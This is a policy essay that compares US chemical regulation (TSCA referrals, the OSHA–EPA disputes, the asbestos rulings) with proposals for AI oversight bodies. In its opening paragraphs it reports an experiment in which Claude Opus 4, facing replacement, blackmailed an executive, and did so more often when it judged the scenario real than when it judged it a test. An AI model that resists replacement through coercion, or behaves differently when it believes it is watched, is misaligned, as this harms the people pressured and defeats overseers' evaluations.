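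A model can also change without a new version, because a product maker can give it different instructions, fine-tune it, or connect it to tools. A test of the model alone may therefore miss an important ability. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, for example, could not have done so without internet access. Chemicals can become more dangerous in combination too: mixing bleach with acid releases chlorine gas. But chemists know a great deal about which substances react, while a developer often has to try a combination of model and tools to see what happens.

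Unlike a molecule, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company that was about to replace it. The model blackmailed an executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Good test results before release may therefore be too reassuring, particularly about how a model behaves. Tests of ability are less affected, because a model that takes over a network during a test has shown that it is able to do so.

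AI models also differ from chemicals in how easily they can be copied. A chemical company needs more raw materials and a larger plant to make ten times as much solvent, so regulators can use tonnage as a rough indicator of exposure. A developer can offer the same model to ten users or ten million without retraining it. American and European laws rely on the computing power used in training, which at best indicates what a model can do, not how many people it affects. The number of users, or the amount of text the model processes, would be a closer equivalent to tonnage.

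Many developers run their models on their own computers and could see how customers use them, whereas a chemical company can't see what happens to a solvent after it leaves the factory. These developers can look for signs of misuse, notice that thousands of people are asking for medical advice, and change the model for everyone at once. If they forecast poorly how people will use a model, they can correct the forecast. But some business customers pay for privacy, and a log of requests doesn't record whether a patient came to harm.

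A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its control over how the model is used. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model without the company's knowledge. They can also train it on the kind of material about cyberattacks that Moonshot removed. Testing the published version is therefore not enough. Before release, the developer would also have to retrain a copy as a hostile user might and measure how much of the hacking ability returned.

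## Can coordination close a gap without new powers?

Test results do little good unless they reach a regulator that can act on them. American agencies began trying to coordinate their work on chemicals in 1977, when four of them formed a liaison group. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, agencies that couldn't order safety tests could ask EPA to order them, and EPA could refer a risk to another agency and demand a reply.

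### The Interagency Regulatory Liaison Group

In August 1977 the heads of EPA, OSHA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) set up the Interagency Regulatory Liaison Group. They and their staff met regularly, according to *Toxic Substances Control Act Oversight* (1978), the record of a U.S. Senate hearing at which an EPA official described the group's first year.

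In March 1978 three of the four agencies together banned most aerosol uses of fluorocarbons. A joint ban made sense because no single agency had authority over every kind of spray can. But the agencies also needed a new power. EPA's part of the ban relied on TSCA, because older laws didn't control fluorocarbons well enough.

The group also worked on how to decide whether a chemical causes cancer. Officials have to make policy choices to decide this, such as whether tumours in rats are reason enough to protect people, and four agencies could easily choose differently. The group published a common approach in a scientific journal in July 1979. That October the Regulatory Council, which represented 35 federal agencies and departments, issued a government-wide statement based partly on the group's work. The CPSC dropped its own cancer policy in favour of the statement.

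Each agency still judged the risks of particular chemicals for itself. According to the National Academies' *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, this was because the agencies dealt with different kinds of exposure, worked to different schedules, and had leaders who wanted to keep some discretion over what to conclude from uncertain evidence.

The liaison group ended in 1981. It was based on an agreement among four officials, not a statute, and a new administration replaced those officials that year. President Reagan preferred to coordinate regulation through the White House budget office, which began to review the costs and benefits of major rules.

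A year later, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, concluded in *Federal Regulation of Cancer-Causing Chemicals* (1982) that the group's premises were still valid. It said agencies should judge the science by common principles and coordinate their responses, though other arrangements might work as well as the group had. ACUS recommended joint advisory panels, joint estimates of exposure and joint economic studies. It also noted that the agencies' decisions had sometimes seemed hard to reconcile, and attributed this mostly to differences in the laws they administered.

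### One chemical and three decisions

Formaldehyde is a good test of that explanation. Manufacturers used it in plywood, insulation, paper and cosmetics, and at least five million Americans were exposed to more than the normal background level. In October 1979 a research institute funded by the chemical industry reported that formaldehyde caused cancer in rats. EPA, OSHA, the CPSC and other agencies then set up a joint panel of government scientists to review the evidence. In November 1980 the panel concluded that "formaldehyde should be presumed to pose a carcinogenic risk to humans."

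Ashford, Ryan and Caldart (1983), in *A Hard Look at Federal Regulation of Formaldehyde*, traced what the agencies did with this conclusion:

| Agency | First steps | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | In March 1981 officials found enough evidence for a priority review and drafted a notice | The new head of the agency delayed the notice, and EPA then decided against the review |
| OSHA | In December 1980 it co-sponsored a bulletin that recommended treating formaldehyde as a possible cause of cancer | It withdrew its sponsorship in 1981, and in January 1982 refused a union request for an emergency limit |
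| CPSC | In February 1981 it proposed a ban on formaldehyde foam insulation | It voted for the ban in February 1982, but a federal court cancelled it in April 1983 |

The law accounts for some of this. OSHA can issue an emergency limit only if workers face "grave danger", which is hard to prove. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) reports that OSHA had not issued one since 1983. But the officials in charge of OSHA changed between the bulletin and the refusal, and those in charge of EPA changed between the draft notice and the decision to drop it, while both agencies' statutes stayed the same. The CPSC, an independent commission whose members served fixed terms, kept to its original course.

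Ashford and colleagues argue that EPA and OSHA abandoned the common cancer policy without admitting it, and may have broken the law by refusing to act. They also thought the CPSC had handled the evidence properly, but the court that cancelled the ban disagreed. Either way, the panel had given every agency the same evidence at the same time, but this wasn't enough to produce the same result.

OSHA eventually acted under pressure from a lawsuit. In 1984 a federal court ordered it to reconsider the unions' request. OSHA asked for information early in 1985 and proposed new rules by the end of that year. In December 1987, eight years after the rat study, it cut the legal limit from 3 parts per million to 1.

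OSHA had the power to regulate formaldehyde in workplaces throughout those eight years but did not use it. Coordination should be best at closing this kind of gap. The shared panel provided the missing information, which removed one reason for inaction, but it did not overcome the reluctance of the people in charge.

### Asking another agency for tests

OSHA can limit workers' exposure to a chemical but can't order its manufacturer to test it. TSCA gave that power to EPA and created the Interagency Testing Committee to tell EPA which chemicals the government most needed to know about. Eight agencies, including OSHA, had seats. Once the committee recommended a chemical, EPA had a year to begin the process of requiring tests or to explain publicly why it would not.

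OSHA used the committee to seek data on how chemicals are absorbed through the skin. OSHA's limits for workplace chemicals came from studies of people and animals breathing them, but a worker may also absorb a solvent through wet gloves. OSHA gave the committee a list of about 600 chemicals, and the committee chose 58 for skin tests. Dear (1994), then the head of OSHA, described this to a Senate subcommittee as a way to get data that OSHA couldn't demand itself. He said the committee had met more than 300 times and recommended tests for 126 chemicals and 43 groups of chemicals.

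Far less testing followed. An early GAO report found that EPA had not required tests on any of the first 38 chemicals or categories on the committee's list. EPA expected a rule requiring a test to take about five years to complete. By the end of September 1989, it had complete results for six of the more than 60,000 chemicals in use, according to GAO's *EPA's Chemical Testing Program Has Made Little Progress* (1990).

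A GAO report (1991) covered test results for 22 chemicals. In a follow-up, GAO looked at what EPA had done about 16 chemicals whose results it had reviewed. EPA had not written a rule of its own for any of them. It had decided to take no further action on eight and had referred four to other agencies or to its own other offices. It was considering more tests on two and waiting for test results on the other two. In 1994, Dear put the number of chemicals tested much higher, "in the hundreds", perhaps because he included tests that companies had agreed to do. He still thought this was far too few for workplaces that used more than half a million chemical products.

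The committee was partly at fault. GAO found that members often missed meetings, which left it short of information it needed to make recommendations. But most of the delay came later, because EPA had to write a regulation for each test and defend it against legal challenge. By 1994 a test rule could take two and a half years and cost EPA up to $234,000. In 1990 GAO had recommended that EPA assign enough staff to finish these rules in a reasonable time. GAO later marked the recommendation as implemented, but noted that EPA still lacked the resources to do it.

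The committee still meets every six months as an advisory body, according to EPA's *Interagency Testing Committee*. It is a useful precedent for AI in one respect, because a medical or financial regulator also needs tests it can't order. Such a regulator might do better by asking the EU's AI Office for them, since that office can test a model without first writing a regulation.

### How a referral works

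Section 9 of TSCA deals with a different problem, in which EPA knows of a risk that another agency may be better placed to control. A referral is the formal procedure for passing it on. The procedure has these steps, as described in GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) and on EPA's current page, *TSCA Section 9 Relationship to Other Federal Laws*:

1. EPA concludes that a chemical presents, or will present, an unreasonable risk.
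2. It decides, at its own discretion, that another agency could prevent the risk or reduce it enough.
3. It sends that agency a report on the risk, publishes the report and sets a deadline for a reply, which must be at least 90 days away.
4. The other agency decides whether the risk exists and whether its own law can deal with it. It publishes its findings and its reasons.

If the other agency replies that there is no such risk, or begins to act against it within 90 days of replying, EPA may not use its main TSCA powers against the same risk. This prevents two agencies from writing rules for the same factory. A referral can also leave a chemical with an agency that is willing to act but slow.

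### Three referrals to OSHA

EPA made only four formal referrals in TSCA's first 18 years. One went to the FDA in 1990 and concerned dioxin in paper food packaging. The other three went to OSHA:

| Chemical | Referral | What OSHA did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,4'-Methylenedianiline (MDA), used in making polyurethane foam | 1985 | It had already announced in 1983 that it was considering a rule | Final standard in August 1992, seven years after the referral |
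| 1,3-Butadiene, used in synthetic rubber | 1985 | It accepted the referral in 1986 and proposed a rule in 1990 | Final standard in November 1996, 11 years after the referral |
| Glycol ethers, solvents in paints and inks | 1986 | It proposed a rule in 1993 | OSHA withdrew the proposal in 2003, after industry had largely stopped using the chemicals |

Most of the delay in regulating butadiene came after the agencies had agreed on the problem. EPA gave OSHA until 8 April 1986 to reply to its referral. OSHA answered that spring that its existing limit left workers at risk and that a stricter one would help. Later that year it formally accepted the referral and asked for comments. The duty to answer therefore worked well, and within about a year of the referral both agencies agreed on the problem and on who should solve it. But employers could still expose workers to 1,000 parts per million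 until OSHA cut the limit to 1 part per million a decade later.

This was slow but not unusual. GAO examined 58 major safety and health standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 and found that they took an average of seven years and nine months, counting from OSHA's first public step towards a rule. Standards finished in the 1990s took nearly ten years. By the same count, MDA took about nine years and butadiene about ten, so a referral doesn't seem to have sped up OSHA's rulemaking.

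Section 9 set a deadline only for OSHA's reply. Deadlines for the rule itself may have helped more. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those nine took an average of four years and seven months. The timetables were not the only help, since Congress also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures for at least three of the nine.

EPA could also share its concerns without a formal referral. It published notices to OSHA about four more chemicals, including formaldehyde. It thought these posed a significant risk to workers, but not an "unreasonable" one once it had considered the costs of regulation. OSHA didn't have to respond. EPA raised concerns with other agencies informally in another 16 cases.

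### Clashing priorities and trade secrets

Dear told the senators that EPA's referrals didn't fit well with OSHA's own plans. OSHA could take on very few projects. In about its first ten years, it completed ten rule-makings on health hazards, one of which covered 14 chemicals. Union petitions and sudden discoveries of danger largely determined which hazards it worked on, according to the National Academies. A referral from EPA therefore competed with requests from people who could sue OSHA or complain to Congress.

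EPA also complained that to make a referral, it had to show that the risk was unreasonable, which in practice required a long comparison of costs and benefits. That comparison was of little use to OSHA, whose statute instead requires it to control health hazards as far as is technically and economically feasible. EPA officials also told GAO that they found it hard to influence agencies with their own priorities.

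Trade secrecy limited what EPA could share with OSHA, even when the agencies wanted to cooperate. Companies could claim that information they gave EPA was confidential, such as how much of a chemical a factory used. EPA then gave OSHA only combined figures for many firms. OSHA might learn, for example, that American factories used 1,000 tonnes of a dangerous solvent without learning which factories to inspect. Some companies also claimed confidentiality for toxicity test results, because they didn't want competitors to know that a chemical interested them.

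AI regulators could easily have the same difficulty. If a developer tells one regulator in confidence that its model handles long documents badly, that regulator might be unable to warn the others. A coordinating body needs a legal right to pass on such information, with penalties for officials who leak it to competitors.

OSHA and EPA tried to improve matters by signing an agreement on referrals in February 1986. From November 1988 they also met with a research institute and the mine safety regulator, eventually every month. In 1994 Dear planned to give EPA a seat on the OSHA committee that would set priorities for new standards. A seat would have addressed his complaint more directly than another agreement about paperwork.

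A referral can also be a way to avoid acting. In February 1985 EPA announced that it would stop working on asbestos rules and refer the problem to OSHA. Members of Congress and environmental groups accused EPA and the White House budget office of subverting the regulatory process. They had reason to be suspicious, since OSHA could protect workers from asbestos but, unlike EPA, couldn't ban it from products. EPA suspended the plan a month later and issued its own rule in 1989, but a court overturned the rule in 1991 because EPA hadn't produced enough evidence for it.

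### What makes coordination bind

American statutes contain many duties to coordinate, and some are much stronger than others. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, arrange them roughly by how much they demand of the agency that is making a decision:

| Type of duty | What the deciding agency must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optional consultation | Nothing, though it may ask for advice | EPA may consult other agencies before it registers a pesticide |
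| Compulsory consultation | Ask for advice before acting | Agencies must consult wildlife officials about projects that could threaten protected species |
| Public response | Answer the advice in public | EPA must act on the Testing Committee's recommendations or publish its reasons |
| Default position | Follow the advice unless it conflicts with the agency's legal duties | The federal energy regulator must do this when it licenses hydroelectric dams |
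| Concurrence | Get the other agency's agreement | The Interior Department needs EPA's consent for rules on coal mining waste |

A duty can be stronger than its wording suggests. Formally, wildlife officials only give advice, but an agency that ignores them risks penalties and defeat in court, so their advice can work almost as a veto. Public responses also gain some force from the courts, because a judge can later examine the reasons an agency gave.

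Agreements between agencies are weaker. They often look like contracts, but courts generally won't enforce them, and an unhappy agency can block one by not cooperating. Freeman and Rossi give the example of power lines across federal land. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits, and the next year nine agencies signed an agreement. It had little effect, and companies continued to apply to one agency after another. The agencies negotiated a new agreement in 2009, with a clear timetable and a single record for each project. Freeman and Rossi think such agreements may need a central coordinator, especially if some agencies are reluctant.

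Most of the duties in the table apply only when an agency is about to do something, such as issue a licence or write a rule, so they have no effect on an agency that does nothing. The Testing Committee's recommendations and section 9 referrals are more useful for closing gaps because they let an outside body start the process. But if the agency responds only by publicly explaining why it won't act, the gap remains unless someone else can step in.

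Congress added such a fallback to section 9 in 2016. If EPA refers a risk and the other agency neither replies nor begins to act in time, EPA must deal with the risk itself. The fallback would not have helped with butadiene, because OSHA replied and began work on a rule, and an agency satisfies the amended law even if it spends ten years on the rule.

### How AI coordinating bodies compare

Experience with chemicals regulation suggests that a coordinating body should be able to obtain information, set deadlines and require an answer, and that someone else should have the power to act if a sector regulator does nothing. Britain's central functions, its Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum and India's proposed AI Governance Group meet almost none of these conditions.

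None of the three bodies has information rights of its own, and sector regulators don't have to respond to their findings. If a regulator ignored a warning, nobody else would have to step in. The British government has set only one deadline, in 2024, and it was for regulators' general plans, not for dealing with a particular fault in a model.

Parliament could supply most of what is missing without giving anyone new power over AI companies. For example, it could let regulators share confidential information and make them reply to a warning within 90 days. These changes would help when a regulator can fix a problem but hasn't noticed it or doesn't want to act. They would help much less in the loan example, where the regulator could reply on time and truthfully that it has no power over the developer. A fallback for that case would need power over the developer, which no coordinating body has.

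## Does a residual authority get used?

For 40 years, EPA rarely used its residual authority under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) to regulate chemicals already on sale. Congress strengthened the law in 2016, and chemical companies now complain that EPA is using it to regulate workplace safety, which they consider OSHA's job.

### What Congress gave EPA in 1976

The 1976 law gave EPA three main powers. A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before it started making a new chemical, and could go ahead if EPA didn't object in that time. EPA could issue a regulation requiring companies to test a chemical. It could also restrict or ban a chemical that presented an unreasonable risk to health or the environment.

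Companies had to hand over any safety data they had on a new chemical, but didn't have to generate any. GAO reported in 2005 that only about 15 percent of the notices contained health or safety test results, so EPA's scientists often judged a new molecule by its resemblance to older ones. Even so, EPA did use this part of the law, taking some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted.

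A law meant to cover what other laws miss can create gaps through its own exclusions. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) excluded pesticides, food, drugs, cosmetics, medical devices, nuclear materials, tobacco, and firearms and ammunition. Most of these already had a safety regulator, but tobacco didn't, and the FDA got power over cigarettes only in 2009.

The largest group of chemicals that escaped review was the about 62,000 already in use. EPA could restrict them or require tests, but it had no duty to review any of them. Bergeson and Engler (2026), who work for a law firm that advises chemical companies, write in *TSCA Chemical Safety* that people mistook this lack of review for approval. Manufacturers then built processes and supply chains around chemicals that EPA had never checked. A company with a new and possibly safer substitute had to put it through a review that the old product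 had not needed.

### 62,000 chemicals and five restrictions

By 2005, GAO found, EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of those 62,000 chemicals. It had restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals:

| Chemical | What EPA restricted |
|---|---|
| PCBs | Manufacture, sale and most uses, as Congress had ordered in TSCA itself |
| Fluorocarbons | Most aerosol sprays |
| Dioxin | The disposal of certain wastes |
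| Hexavalent chromium | Water treatment in the cooling towers of air-conditioning systems |
| Asbestos | Almost all products, until a court overturned most of the ban |

In 29 years, EPA issued only three fairly narrow restrictions besides the PCB rule, which Congress ordered, and the asbestos rule, which mostly failed.

Many chemicals are harmless or out of use, so these figures don't prove that EPA neglected thousands of dangerous ones. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) counted 86,631 chemicals on the public list in February 2022, of which companies were actively making or using 42,039. But it noted that most had never been evaluated for serious risks, so the short list of restrictions doesn't show that the rest are safe.

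### The asbestos rule and *Corrosion Proof Fittings*

EPA began work on asbestos in 1979. In July 1989 it banned almost all products that contained it, in stages over about seven years. Companies challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, which overturned most of it in 1991 in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges didn't doubt that asbestos causes cancer. They asked whether EPA had proved what TSCA required:

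1. The risk had to be "unreasonable", which meant weighing the harm against the usefulness of the product and the cost of losing it.
2. The restriction had to be the "least burdensome" one that would protect people adequately.
3. The rule had to rest on "substantial evidence".

EPA failed mainly on the second point. It had compared a full ban with doing almost nothing. The court wanted it to start with the mildest option, such as a warning label, weigh the costs and benefits, and move to a stricter option only if the milder one didn't protect people. EPA also had to study what companies would use instead of asbestos. A water company, for example, might replace asbestos cement pipes with plastic ones made from vinyl chloride, which also causes cancer.

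The cost of saving a life varied widely between products. EPA expected the whole ban to save between 148 and 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, which comes to about $5 million a life at most. The figures for some products were far worse:

| Product | Cost of the ban | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | $128–227 million | 3 | $43–76 million |
| Roof shingles | $23–34 million | 0.32 | $72–106 million |
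| Roof coatings | $46–181 million | 3.33 | $14–54 million |

The judges remarked that swallowed toothpicks would probably kill about twice as many Americans over the same 13 years as these three bans would save. EPA had also relied on benefits it couldn't quantify, partly because asbestos cancers take decades to appear. The court said these benefits could decide a close case but couldn't make up for a gap this large.

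That reasoning is persuasive for shingles but less so for brakes. EPA estimated that banning asbestos in brakes and similar parts would save more than 100 lives, and the court praised its work on those products. But the court overturned that part of the ban too, because EPA hadn't properly examined whether cars with asbestos-free brakes would crash more often. The court upheld the ban only for products that nobody was making or importing at the time.

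According to Bergeson and Engler, many people concluded that EPA could never meet this standard if it couldn't do so for asbestos, and the decision effectively ended its attempts to ban existing chemicals. EPA's next ban came in 2019, on consumer sales of paint strippers containing methylene chloride.

American use of asbestos fell anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s, partly because sick workers sued. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, traces the modern wave of asbestos claims to a 1973 decision by the Fifth Circuit itself. Compensation claims can therefore drive a dangerous product off the market without a regulator, but only after many people have become ill.

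### Why EPA did so little

EPA restricted only a handful of chemicals in the 15 years before the 1991 decision. The decision helps explain why new restrictions stopped almost completely afterward. The burden of proof was probably the main obstacle after 1991 and one of several before it.

Another obstacle was the lack of data. To require a test, EPA first had to find that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that large amounts of it were entering the environment. It also had to show that existing data were insufficient. EPA therefore often needed data on a chemical's dangers before it could require tests. Bergeson and Engler count only 130 test rules in over 30 years. In 1998 EPA looked at nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest amounts, and found a full set of basic safety data for 7 percent of them and none for 43 percent.

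EPA also had work it could not put off. In the late 1970s it had to compile the list of existing chemicals and set up its review of new ones. TSCA set a 90-day deadline for reviewing a new chemical but none for reviewing an existing one, so existing chemicals had to wait.

There is less evidence about money for this period. EPA could charge a company at most $2,500 to review a new chemical, so it depended on Congress for nearly all its funds. GAO complained in 1990 that EPA had too few staff for test rules, which suggests that money mattered but doesn't show how much more EPA would have done with a larger budget.

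Deference to other agencies is probably the weakest explanation for why EPA restricted so few chemicals under TSCA. EPA made four formal referrals in 18 years, far too few to explain the lack of restrictions across 62,000 chemicals. TSCA also directed EPA to use its other laws, such as the Clean Air Act, where those would deal with a risk well enough. That lowers the number of TSCA restrictions without necessarily leaving anyone unprotected.

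### What changed in 2016

By the 2010s, chemical companies wanted reform too. California, Washington and other states had begun to write their own chemicals laws, and companies preferred one national system. Congress passed the reform with support from both parties:

| | 1976 law | 2016 law |
|---|---|---|
| New chemicals | A company could start after 90 days if EPA did nothing | A company must wait for EPA's decision |
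| Tests | EPA had to write a regulation | EPA can issue an order |
| Existing chemicals | EPA could review them | EPA must review them, at least 20 at a time, by fixed deadlines |
| Is the risk unreasonable? | EPA weighed it against costs | EPA must leave costs out of this decision |
| Choice of restriction | The least burdensome that gives adequate protection | Whatever is necessary to remove the unreasonable risk |
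| Fees | Up to $2,500 per new chemical | Up to a quarter of the programme's costs, with an annual limit |

The reform removed the legal test that the asbestos ban had failed, and it required EPA to do work it could previously postpone. EPA did more as a result, but slowly. It began with ten existing chemicals, including asbestos and methylene chloride. GAO found that EPA published the scope of all ten evaluations on time but missed all but one of the later deadlines. EPA did not use its new power to order testing until 2020, four years after the reform.

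By spring 2026, EPA had finished 15 to 21 evaluations of existing chemicals, depending on the source. Even 21 is about one in every 2,000 chemicals in active use.

EPA told GAO that the delays were mainly due to too few staff and too little money. GAO partly blamed EPA's planning. In March 2021, EPA had assessed which skills it lacked, but officials soon considered the results out of date and had no long-term plan for recruiting and keeping specialists.

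The change in the rule for new chemicals slowed EPA's decisions. According to Bergeson and Engler, EPA used to decide on more than 700 new chemicals a year, but from 2017 to 2024 it averaged 185. A review now takes more than 500 days on average, though the legal limit is 180. EPA restricts about 85 percent of new chemicals in some way, compared with about 24 percent before. Delays keep older chemicals in use when a new one would be safer, and some companies now prefer to launch their products in Europe, despite REACH. Campaigners may still see the added restrictions as overdue caution.

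### The dispute over OSHA's territory

Bloomberg Government's *Debate Swirls Over Agency Oversight of Workplace Chemical Safety* (2026) counted 21 evaluations, all of which found excessive risks to workers. The 2016 law required EPA to remove those risks, so the agency began writing limits for workplace air, which had been OSHA's job.

EPA's limits for methylene chloride were much lower than OSHA's. Its eight-hour limit was 2 parts per million, compared with OSHA's 25, and its 15-minute limit, Jones reports, was 16 parts per million, compared with OSHA's 125. The American Chemistry Council and other industry groups argued in court that EPA should first have asked OSHA whether it could set a lower limit. In a similar case about asbestos, they said EPA had assumed without any analysis that OSHA couldn't do enough.

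The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the United Steelworkers replied that TSCA lets EPA choose when to refer a risk. They also pointed out that EPA had the power to protect workers before the 2016 reform and that the reform confirmed it. David Michaels, a former head of OSHA, told Bloomberg Government that waiting for OSHA would not work. OSHA had issued only three exposure limits in 25 years, and most of its roughly 500 limits dated from the 1960s or earlier.

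OSHA's limit for methylene chloride is newer, from 1997, but OSHA never claimed it made the solvent safe. It estimated that between three and four in every 1,000 workers exposed to 25 parts per million throughout their working lives would develop cancer as a result. It set the limit there because it had to show that employers had the money and technology to comply. The limit also doesn't protect self-employed decorators, because they have no employer.

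The unions have the stronger practical argument. When EPA referred butadiene to OSHA in 1985, OSHA took 11 years to set a new limit. Industry is more convincing when it says that EPA should explain why OSHA's powers are inadequate. A written comparison of the two agencies' powers would have taken far less time than a referral and given judges something to review.

In December 2024 EPA and OSHA signed a memorandum on existing chemicals, which EPA describes as a way to formalise their coordination and improve protection for workers. The memorandum didn't end the dispute, and in a report attached to EPA's 2026 budget, Congress told the agency to revise it. By April 2026 the two agencies had begun talks.

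By then, some members of Congress were circulating a draft bill that would bar EPA from issuing a rule "inconsistent" with another agency's rule on the same chemical. Bob Nocco, a risk specialist who had worked with industry on the 2016 reform, thought this would force EPA to accept OSHA's weaker limits. Randy Rabinowitz, a lawyer for the unions, saw no inconsistency, because an employer that meets a limit of 2 parts per million also meets one of 25. In July an industry coalition asked the two agencies to align their rules and remove duplicate standards, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Coalition Urges Single Federal Standard for Chemical Safety* (2026).

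### Five rules, and what became of them

Since 2016 EPA has completed the full process, from evaluation to final rule, for five chemicals. It issued all five rules in 2024, the last year of the Biden administration, and opponents took every one of them to court:

| Chemical | What the 2024 rule did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Chrysotile asbestos | Banned the remaining uses | The Fifth Circuit dismissed all challenges in November 2026 |
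| Methylene chloride | Banned 40 of 53 uses and limited the rest | The Fifth Circuit cancelled it in September 2026 |
| Perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent | Banned all consumer uses and many others | A court paused the case so that EPA could revise the rule |
| Trichloroethylene, a degreaser | Banned it | EPA is reconsidering the rule |
| Carbon tetrachloride, used to make other chemicals | Required workplace controls | It was still in court in spring 2026 |

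The 2016 reform removed the words "least burdensome", but it kept the requirement for substantial evidence and allowed EPA to act only "to the extent necessary". The court relied on both provisions in the methylene chloride case. Bergeson concludes that EPA can no longer set aside information in its records without strong reasons. The decision left OSHA's 25 parts per million as the federal workplace limit, ten years after Congress told EPA to deal with the solvent.

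EPA had weakened the rule's defence by dropping two of the positions behind it, and the judges asked about those positions at a hearing in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025). The unions wanted to defend the rule, but the court had twice refused to let the AFL-CIO join the case, according to Borst's *Court tosses union’s bid to defend rule on deadly solvent* (2024).

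The asbestos ban survived for a different reason. None of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them or their members, so the court didn't consider EPA's evidence. Engelhardt (2026) notes in the court's opinion, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, that the industry groups' opening brief had almost nothing on this point. Gelman calls the rule the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal. It doesn't cover the asbestos already in old buildings, and a better-prepared challenger might have defeated it.

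EPA may weaken the other rules itself. Its limit for perchloroethylene in workplace air was 0.14 parts per million, about 700 times lower than OSHA's, and that limit was among the parts of the rule EPA wanted to revise (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule*). In March 2026 EPA expected to finish the new version in 2027. That month, unions that had sued over trichloroethylene, arguing that the rule was too weak, dropped their lawsuit and turned to opposing industry groups as EPA reconsidered the ban (Borst, 2026, *Labor unions U-turn on chemical solvent case*). In July EPA gave companies more time to install air monitors and safety devices to protect workers from two chemicals (Borst, 2026, *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals*).

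Part of this instability comes from the law's wording. Congress never defined "unreasonable risk", and EPA has written three different sets of rules for evaluating it since 2016. Until 2024, courts usually accepted an agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves what such phrases mean. That should eventually make the law more stable, but a new authority with a vague statute could spend years finding out what it is allowed to do.

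### Who must prove what about an AI model

A residual AI authority under a law like the original TSCA would have trouble even with the loan example. It would need some evidence that the model's estimates of irregular earnings were wrong before it could order tests of them, and the developer and the banks would have most of that evidence. If the authority then wanted to act, it might be able to publish a warning, require a human check, block income estimates, or withdraw the model. If ten industries used the model, a "least burdensome" test could mean comparing the costs and benefits of these four options in each industry, or 40 combinations.

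The opposite approach would make every developer prove its model is safe. That avoids the problem of missing data, but nobody has defined a safe level for most of a model's abilities. It could also cause delays like those in EPA's new chemicals programme since 2016, and a model that waited 500 days for a decision would be out of date by the time anyone could use it.

Legislators could require more evidence for some steps than for others. A reasonable suspicion could be enough for the authority to order a test at the developer's expense, while an order to withdraw a model would need much stronger evidence. Legislators would also have to decide what happens to a new model if the authority misses its deadline. The 1976 law let the company go ahead, but the 2016 law makes it wait. An AI law could, for example, let most models go ahead after 30 days but hold back any that had shown a listed dangerous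 ability in tests.

Under TSCA, a company can't challenge a finding of unreasonable risk until EPA has also written the rule based on it. In the methylene chloride case, EPA's first evaluation came out in 2020 and the court rejected its approach in 2026. If developers could appeal an AI authority's findings immediately, the authority would learn of mistakes sooner, but developers could also use appeals to delay its orders.

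### Models that are already in use

A law that covered only new AI models would exempt existing ones from review, as TSCA did with the 62,000 chemicals already on the market. The effect might be smaller for AI, because developers replace models within months and an exemption would usually end when the model was retired. But a hospital can run an open-weight model for as long as it likes, and a developer might keep updating an exempt model to avoid review of a new one.

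As a partial remedy, TSCA lets EPA require a company to give notice before it puts an existing chemical to a significant new use. This approach would suit AI better than it suits chemicals. An AI authority could require notice before a developer connected an old model to bank accounts or gave it control of other software. The authority wouldn't have to review every older model, but could start with those that have the most users, as long as the law set a deadline. EPA's record before 2016 suggests that without a deadline, the authority would put off reviewing older models indefinitely.

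### Who pays for the work

An AI authority would need specialists whom developers also want to hire, so it would probably have even more trouble finding staff than EPA. Fees from developers could pay for these specialists. A fee of 0.1 percent of annual revenue would raise $10 million a year from a developer with revenue of $10 billion.

Fees also give the companies that pay them some influence. Congress set EPA's new fees to expire at the end of September 2026 unless renewed. Bergeson and Engler called this a "strategic opportunity" to change other parts of TSCA, especially the review of new chemicals. A permanent charge on AI developers would give them fewer chances to seek weaker rules in exchange for supporting the authority's funding.

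### When the authority should give way

TSCA lets EPA decide when another agency should take over a risk, and the parties in the methylene chloride case disagreed about what that meant. An AI law could be more precise about conflicts between regulators' rules. Suppose the FCA accepted a model whose income estimates were wrong by up to 5 percent, and an AI authority set the limit at 2 percent. A developer that met the stricter limit would meet both, as in Rabinowitz's argument about solvents. But if one regulator required a bank to keep customers' conversations for five years and another required it to delete them after one year, the bank couldn't obey both, and the law would have to specify which rule took priority.

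Nocco suggested that EPA should write the workplace rules for chemicals and OSHA should enforce them. In the loan example, the AI authority would set the standard for the model and deal with the developer, while the FCA, whose supervisors already know the banks, would check how they used the model. But the authority would depend on the FCA to assign staff to enforce another agency's standard, and OSHA gave low priority to the chemicals that EPA referred to it.
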